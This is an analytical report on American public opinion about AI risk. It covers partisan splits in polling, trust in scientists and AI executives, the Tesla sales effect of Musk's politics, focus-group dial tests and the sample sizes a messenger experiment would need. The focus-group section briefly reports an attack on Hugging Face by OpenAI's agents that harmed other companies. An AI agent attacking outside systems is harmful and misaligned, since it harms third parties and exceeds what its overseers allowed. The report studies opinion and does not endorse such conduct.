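
These results are compatible because the polls measured different views. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts everyone who was at least somewhat concerned, including the 38% who were very concerned. The Politico figure, cited in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), counts people who think the catastrophe is possible. YouGov polled people on a claim that the catastrophe is certain, which it adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky without naming him. Many people, including many AI researchers, could sincerely accept the milder statements and reject Yudkowsky's.

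A 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The words "could eventually" make the statement easy to agree with, and the institute favours regulation, but the small gap between the parties fits later polls on risk. The poll is also three years old, from a time when Biden was president, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, and few of the technologists had publicly chosen a side.

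### Which party governs

The change of president best explains the reversal in confidence about government regulation. Supporters of the party in power tend to trust the government more, whatever the subject. Pew's results closely fit this pattern, as does Democrats' preference for the EU over the US government.

It explains the trend in concern less well. Republicans' concern fell between 2023 and 2025, as Trump replaced Biden. But Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when their own party held the White House, and by only 5 points between 2023 and 2025. The spread of ChatGPT, which people in both parties noticed, is a more obvious cause of the earlier rise.

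If these views depend on which party governs, Republicans should become the more distrustful party again under the next Democratic president. If the parties instead settle into fixed positions, as they did on climate change, Democrats should stay more worried whoever wins.

### Trump's support for the industry

Trump has also given Republicans a cue about AI itself, by praising the industry, opposing limits and mocking the warnings. The gap in the AP-NORC poll fits this explanation, since Republicans were less likely than in June to think AI was moving too fast.

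However, many Republicans seem not to have received the cue. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump's first remarks on the slowdown. The results sheet lists no sponsor. In the poll, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said they put safety before innovation in AI. Only 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% were not sure.

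Among Republicans, 77% approved of the president's performance in office, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Among Democrats, 4% approved of his handling of AI policy.

Trump's opposition to a slowdown can't influence Republicans who don't know about it. As more of them learn of it, some may adopt his view, which would widen the gap further. Voters divided over global warming after a similar delay. Republicans may instead disagree with Trump once they learn his position, as many did over data centres.

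### China

Rivalry with China gives people a reason to oppose slowing AI development even if they think AI is dangerous. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Republicans were also more likely to say that China was ahead in AI (30%) than that the United States was (17%). A slowdown looks worse to someone who believes the United States is behind.

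This helps to explain why the parties can agree about the dangers of AI but disagree about how fast to develop it. Politico's poll found the public as a whole split over whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead.

Other polls that mentioned China have found much stronger support for caution. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 80% of voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 20% preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports majorities for caution across all groups. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 voters by his own polling firm, Change Research, in which most preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead.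 Fox's question was easier because it did not ask respondents to accept falling behind in exchange for caution. Change Research's question did, and a majority still chose stricter rules, so the difference from Politico's result may lie in the exact wording or in the five months between those two polls.

Competition with China better explains why the parties differ on the pace of AI development than why the gap seems to have grown over the summer. Republicans already wanted American leadership in June, when YouGov found only a 5-point gap. But the argument about China mattered little to voters until somebody proposed slowing down. After Amodei did, and Trump replied that whoever won AI would win, Republicans' existing preference for American leadership could start to affect their answers about speed.

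### Jobs

Democrats worry more than Republicans about losing work to AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 50% of employed Democrats were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. In the summer, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for employment over the next ten years. Worry about work could explain some of the rise in Democrats' general concern, since people may be thinking about their jobs when a pollster asks about AI in daily life.

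Age may explain part of the difference between the parties. Concern among adults over 30 rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, but it has kept rising among younger adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Young people are more likely to be Democrats, so growing concern among them will partly show up in polls as growing concern among Democrats.

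Worry about jobs explains Republicans' answers less well. Nothing happened between 2023 and 2025 to make Republican workers feel safer from automation, yet their concern about AI fell by 9 points. Partisanship may also be causing the economic worry. People tend to be gloomier about the economy when the other party is in power, and a Democrat who expects the worst of Trump's economy may expect the worst of AI too.

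### Whether the timing fits technologists' politics

Technologists' political choices could have affected public opinion in two ways. Voters might have believed warnings more when the speaker supported their own party. Or they might have judged AI by its makers' political allies, so that Republicans came to like it more, and Democrats less, as leading figures in AI befriended Trump.

There is little evidence that a political ally's warnings made Republicans more worried about AI. Elon Musk is the best-known ally of a Republican president to have warned that AI might annihilate humanity, and he continued to do so while working for Trump in early 2025. If Republicans had followed him, their concern should have risen between 2023 and June 2025, but it fell. Pew's polls can't rule out that it would have fallen further without his warnings.

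The idea that AI became more attractive by association fits the polls better. Republicans' concern fell and Democrats' rose over the same two years in which Musk and Marc Andreessen endorsed Trump and Sam Altman gave to his inauguration. But Trump also won an election and took over AI policy in those years, which could have had the same effect even if every technologist had stayed silent. The largest rise in Democrats' concern was also over by 2023, before any of these events.

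Polls show no sign that hostility towards Anthropic turned Republicans against the regulation it favoured after Trump banned the company from government work at the end of February 2026. Pew had finished its survey on confidence in regulation a few days before the ban, so the ban can't have caused the reversal Pew found. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation went from 53% in the spring to 58% in the summer, though that rise could be due to chance.

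The September evidence is harder to interpret. Amodei, a supporter of Harris, called for a slowdown, and two weeks later fewer Republicans than in June thought that AI was moving too fast. This could have happened because Republicans discounted a Democrat's warning, because they followed Trump, who attacked the warning within a day, or because they were worried about China. Musk had backed the general direction of Amodei's call, which should have made Republicans less likely to discount it. Pollsters measuring concern and views on AI's pace did not ask people whose warnings they had heard, so their results can't separate these explanations.

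### Other countries

Parties differ so much between countries that most international comparisons use a left-right scale instead. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that AI needed regulation, and found strong support for regulation in all seven countries. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a serious risk, but it had no clear connection with left-right position.

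In an experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg, who work at the universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm, also showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected the choice. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a difference roughly four times as large as for either of the other features. Again, whether people were on the left or the right made no difference.

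This suggests that disagreement over regulating AI does not follow automatically from being on the left or the right. But the result is an average over seven countries, and Americans were only about a seventh of the sample, so it could miss an American divide. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, not human extinction, and they did not mention any party or politician. The American polls also show small party gaps on questions like that.

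Views differed more between countries than between left and right. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, more modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. People in five countries preferred international regulation to national regulation, but in the two countries that lead in AI, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

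## Whom Americans believe about the dangers of AI

In polls, Americans say they trust independent scientists on AI more than the heads of AI companies. They divide sharply by party over Elon Musk, but many have no opinion of Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. A few researchers have tested messages about AI on audiences, but no published experiment appears to have tested the same warning about AI risk with different named technologists giving it, so the evidence on how a technologist's politics affect belief in their warnings is indirect.

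### Scientists, executives and officials

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the sources people most trusted for guidance on AI safety included university AI researchers, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. About one in five trusted nobody. That share was higher among people who had never used AI (35%), Republican women (31%), conservatives (29%) and rural people (29%).

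It was also 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so distrust of experts does not always mean disbelief in the danger. Someone may trust no AI expert because they already think the experts are building something dangerous.

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents' knowledge of what AI could already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted AI companies' executives and engineers about as much as they trusted university researchers. They were also less worried about AI. Forty-eight percent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 79% of the highest scorers. But the test counted deceiving people and resisting shutdown among AI's existing abilities. People who already feared AI may have scored well partly because they assumed it could do such things.

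The polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults in May 2026 whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted independent scientists a lot or some, compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. The network had little reason to make executives look bad, because Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia helped to sponsor the gala where it presented these results.

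On regulation, 34% of respondents preferred the judgement of their own member of Congress, 26% preferred that of an AI company's chief executive and 40% were not sure. Among people who used AI several times a day, 44% preferred the executive. The Washington AI Network concludes that heavy use of AI divides Americans more than party or age does, but its announcement gives no figures by party. A survey in early October, reported in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), again found that many people either trusted neither party on AI or were unsure.

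### AI scientists and climate scientists

Few surveys compare trust in AI scientists with trust in other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a representative panel of Americans to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 qualities (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*). The ratings run from 1 to 5, and higher is always more favourable. About 1,500 to 1,700 people answered each time.

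| | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| Liberals' average rating minus conservatives' | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Variation that ideology accounts for | 31% | 17% | 2% |

Americans rated AI scientists below climate scientists and scientists in general, and they doubted AI scientists' trustworthiness much more than their competence. But liberals and conservatives disagreed far less about AI scientists than about climate scientists. The ideological difference over AI scientists shrank from 0.48 points in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025, while the difference over scientists in general stayed at 0.85. People who watched more Fox News gave climate scientists lower ratings, but by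 2025 watching Fox had no clear link with ratings of AI scientists. Ideology also helped predict support for government funding of climate science and of science in general, but not of AI research.

This is encouraging for AI scientists who want both sides to listen, but the last interviews took place in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says AI has not become a political issue in the United States, "at least not yet".

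The low ratings also mean something different for AI than they would for climate change. People who distrust climate scientists usually doubt that the planet is in danger, whereas people who think AI scientists are causing unintended harm already agree with part of what Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned about. Respondents may have been rating the people who build AI rather than those who warn of it, and many prominent researchers do both. The ratings therefore can't show how readily people would believe an AI scientist who said the technology was dangerous.

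### Musk, Altman and Amodei

Among the technologists who have warned of AI risk, Musk is unusually well known. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), only 3% of Americans had never heard of him, while 38% viewed him favourably and 58% unfavourably. Opinion of him has become extremely partisan. The first two rows of the table come from NBC News polls cited in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025), and the third from YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026).

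| Date | Democrats with a favourable view of Musk | Republicans with a favourable view | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 21% | 30% | 9 |
| March 2025 | 4% | 75% | 71 |
| January 2026 | 8% | 67% | 59 |

The parties disagree about Musk's ability as well as his character. When YouGov asked people which words on a list described him, 62% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans chose "corrupt", while 7% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose "brilliant". Dislike of his politics may have lowered Democrats' opinion of his intelligence, though some people may have been reluctant to choose a compliment for someone they disliked.

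Wealth and fame alone do not have this effect. Pew Research Center found that more Americans disliked Mark Zuckerberg than liked him, too, but that Republicans and Democrats differed much less in their views of him.

Democrats' concern about AI rose while they were turning against Musk, so they do not seem to have rejected his warnings because they disliked him. Their concern might still have risen further if they had liked him, and they could also hear similar warnings from people they liked better.

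Altman and Amodei are much less familiar. In an April 2026 survey of 2,000 adults, 50% did not know who Amodei was, 24% viewed him neutrally, 12% favourably and 13% unfavourably (Verasight, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026). In the same survey, 31% did not know who Altman was, 18% viewed him favourably and 28% unfavourably (Verasight, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026). In December 2025, 44% of registered voters had no opinion of Altman (Tech Oversight, *National Tracking Poll*, 2025).

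Pollsters seldom publish opinions of either man by party. If half of adults could not identify Amodei, his support for Kamala Harris cannot have directly affected what that half thought of his warnings. They would first have had to learn of it from someone else, such as the president, who called Amodei's company "radical left". Amodei has probably become better known since he called for a slowdown in September.

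Amodei fares worse in polls of young people than in the April survey, but this may be misleading. In August, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 which technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 70% did not trust Musk and 69% did not trust Altman. More than three-quarters did not trust Amodei, according to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026).

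Amodei's figure may be lower than Musk's or Altman's because many young people had never heard of him and so did not say that they trusted him. This explanation is more likely than that they had considered his record and found him less responsible. If it is correct, his figure measures obscurity as well as distrust, and we should not use it to rank the three men.

### The reputations of AI companies

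More Americans know the companies than know the people who run them, and the companies' reputations have begun to divide by party. Every year the news site Axios and the market research firm Harris publish reputation scores for the 100 companies most on Americans' minds. In 2024 OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios. The gap had also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and Musk's company X. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th, and Anthropic's scores differed by only 1 point between the parties.

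The Harris Poll (2026) says that technology companies used to have better reputations among Democrats and now have better ones among Republicans. It attributes the reversal partly to Democrats' fears about jobs and the concentration of power, and to the administration's enthusiasm for AI. Altman's donation to Trump's inauguration fund could have contributed to the partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation, but the gap also widened for other AI companies, so his donation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

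The scores are imprecise because only about 325 people rated each company, perhaps 115 of them from each party. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 20 points, the margin of error on a partisan gap is about 5 points either way. OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to be chance, but Anthropic's true gap could be anywhere from 6 points in one direction to 4 in the other. Only people who said they were familiar with a company rated it, and those familiar with Anthropic may have been an unusual group.

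The Harris Poll ratings don't show whether Anthropic kept Republicans' respect after Trump attacked it. They were collected between 13 February and 3 March, and Trump banned the company from government work only at the end of February, so most of them probably came before the ban. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) is better evidence because it took place in May, after the ban. People from both parties praised Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon. But they were praising its position on surveillance and weapons, and someone could admire that while thinking the company's warnings about superintelligence absurd.

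### Musk's politics and Tesla sales

The best evidence that a technologist's politics can change what people do comes from car sales. Gillingham and colleagues, four economists at Yale, studied monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in each American county from March 2020 to April 2025. They estimate that without Musk's political activities, Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more cars in America, or 67% to 83% more, from October 2022, when he completed his purchase of Twitter, to April 2025.

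The economists could not see how individual buyers voted, so they used the Democratic share of each county's vote in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Tesla had been gaining ground faster in Democratic counties. Simply comparing how sales changed afterwards in more and less Democratic counties would therefore be unreliable, because it assumes that sales in both would otherwise have changed in the same way.

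Gillingham and colleagues therefore used two other methods. They first extended the earlier sales trend in a straight line and measured how far actual sales departed from it. They also compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, assuming that every buyer who gave up on Tesla bought one of those instead. The two methods gave similar results. The trend line may exaggerate the loss, because enthusiasm for a new kind of car usually levels off. In the comparison, sales lost to a rival's attractive new model could be wrongly attributed to Musk if the model appealed mainly to Democrats. Neither problem makes it likely that Musk's politics had no effect, but the number of lost sales is less certain than the direction of the effect.

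A Democrat can refuse to buy a Tesla and still believe Musk's warnings about AI, because buying the car gives him money and displays his product to the neighbours, while believing him does neither. Cars also have close substitutes. If a Tesla and a rival seem almost equally good, mild dislike of Musk is enough to decide the purchase, but it need not change anyone's estimate of a danger. However, buyers can test-drive a car and nobody can test a forecast about superintelligence in the same way, so people may rely more on the speaker's reputation when they judge a warning than when they choose a car.

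Most people who gave up on Tesla still bought an electric or hybrid car, and Gillingham and colleagues estimate that Musk's politics raised his competitors' sales of these cars by 17% to 22%. Democrats who stop listening to Musk might similarly keep worrying about AI and listen more to Hinton. Republicans who distrust Amodei have fewer obvious alternatives, because the best-known technologist on their side is Musk, and his warnings do not seem to have made them more worried.

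### Focus groups on AI risk

The research firm Engagious came closer to testing warnings themselves. It held two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, in which conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script began with familiar problems such as lost jobs, harm to children and loss of privacy, went on to catastrophic dangers, and ended with proposals for regulation.

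In the first round, in July, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make AI, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most of the participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious says the account had a "sizable persuasive effect". The new script worked with men and women of both ideologies, and participants took seriously what people had earlier dismissed as conjecture.

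The first result is hard to explain by the speakers' parties. Republicans mostly like Musk and Democrats overwhelmingly dislike him, so his name should have helped with conservatives and hurt with liberals, but the opposite happened. Altman and Amodei may have cancelled out Musk's effect, since Engagious tested the three names together. Conservatives may also have distrusted all three as technology executives, or suspected them of exaggerating the power of the AI they sell. Liberals may also have been more worried about AI before the session and needed less convincing.

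The second script's success makes sense whatever the participants thought of executives, because it described something that had already happened, while believing the first meant trusting three businessmen's forecast. People still had to take OpenAI's word for part of the story, but the company had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing failure, and the companies it had harmed could contradict its account.

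In the first round, participants supported six policies for regulating AI whether or not they feared an AI catastrophe. The second script's proposals included safety tests by the Department of Energy, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis, and tighter controls on exports of AI chips. Conservatives accepted specific measures more easily than the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals in the second round, including a woman who asked "Who's regulating the regulators?", doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

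Conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. People who doubted executives' warnings evidently doubted the industry's promises too. When Engagious tested an optimistic script opposed to the safety message, participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, and were not convinced that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

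These results are suggestive, but focus groups are small, and Engagious does not report the number of participants or name a sponsor. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two scripts, which also differed in other ways. The second script included an admission that AI risk sounded like science fiction, which led participants to bring up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the more effective claim that it is dehumanising. More details of the Hugging Face attack also came out between the two rounds. Any of these changes could have made the second script more persuasive, so the results cannot show how much removing the three names mattered.

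### Randomised tests of the source

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly attributed claims about AI and the environment to either scientists or a news article. Of the 2,142 Americans in the study, some read that AI could cut the energy that buildings use, others read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The table shows how far each message moved the average rating from the control group's.

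| Message | From scientists | From a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message made a difference of about 50 points, while changing its source made a difference of at most 2. The source mattered for only one outcome, people's preference between an ordinary refrigerator and one with AI, and the researchers measured so many outcomes that this result could easily be chance. The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points, so a warning about electricity use can make people more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

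But the scientists and the news article were both anonymous, neither had any visible politics, and the texts were otherwise almost identical. Readers in the experiment cared little about the profession of an unnamed source, but they might react differently to a famous one whose politics they disliked.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the effect of politics in their experiment on whether ChatGPT could talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics. The notice that cut its persuasive effect by 28% called the chatbot biased against the reader's party and described Altman's politics. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and had recently criticised their party, and saw a photograph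 of him with Trump at the White House. The researchers used only true details to present Altman as an opponent of each party.

The information about Altman seems to have added little. A notice that mentioned only the chatbot's bias reduced persuasion by 23%, and the difference between that and the 28% for the notice that included Altman could be due to chance. A third notice, which said that AI systems can be biased but not in which direction, had almost no effect. People apparently discounted the chatbot because they thought it was biased against their side, and general doubts about its accuracy mattered little.

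Participants who read the notice about Altman still paid attention to the chatbot, writing more and arguing with it more than those who had read no notice. But fewer of them completely reversed their original view (22%, compared with 34%). The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, and it was no stronger among people who disliked the other party most, as it should have been if affective polarisation were the main reason for the resistance.

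This is the closest randomised evidence on how a technologist's politics affect belief, but the messenger was a chatbot rather than Altman, and the subject was economics rather than AI risk. People also have a practical reason to care about Altman's politics when they use a chatbot, because its maker might bias its answers. That reason would not apply in the same way to a warning from Altman himself.

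Nobody seems to have tested this more directly by showing people the same warning about AI risk under the names of different technologists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard before and after a book talk in March, but a study of one event cannot show what the same people would have thought after hearing a speaker with different politics.

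### How many people a direct test would need

A direct test would compare how supporters of two parties respond to each of two messengers. The difference between the parties in how much the messenger matters is hard to measure because it combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error.

If about half the people in each of the four cells believe the warning, the number needed in each cell is

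*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 × 0.5 × 0.5) / *d*²

where *d* is the difference to be detected, as a proportion. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The middle bracket adds up the variation in the four cells, each of which contributes 0.5 × 0.5. For a difference of 5 points, *d* is 0.05 and *n* is 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 3,100.

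| Difference between the parties' responses | People in each cell | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| 10 points | 780 | 3,100 |
| 15 points | 350 | 1,400 |
| 25 points | 125 | 500 |

The first row fits the calculation of Brodeur and colleagues, who needed 394 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 10 points on a yes-or-no question. Detecting an effect of 5 points takes four times as many people. Testing whether the effect differs between two parties, rather than whether two groups' answers differ, doubles the number again, to roughly 3,100 in each group.

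The cost is not prohibitive, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their experiments on alarming headlines. Researchers could also ask about people's beliefs both before and after the warning, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did. If the earlier answers accounted for half the variation in the later ones, about 1,550 people in each cell would be enough. But people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

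Real technologists differ in more than their politics, and a larger sample would not solve that problem. If Republicans believed Musk more than Amodei, the reason might be his party, his rocket company or his fame. Researchers could use several technologists from each side, or keep the same person and vary which true facts people learn about his politics, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did with Altman. Amodei would suit the second approach well while many Americans still do not know him. All participants could read the same warning from him, and a random half could also read that he supported Harris in 2024.
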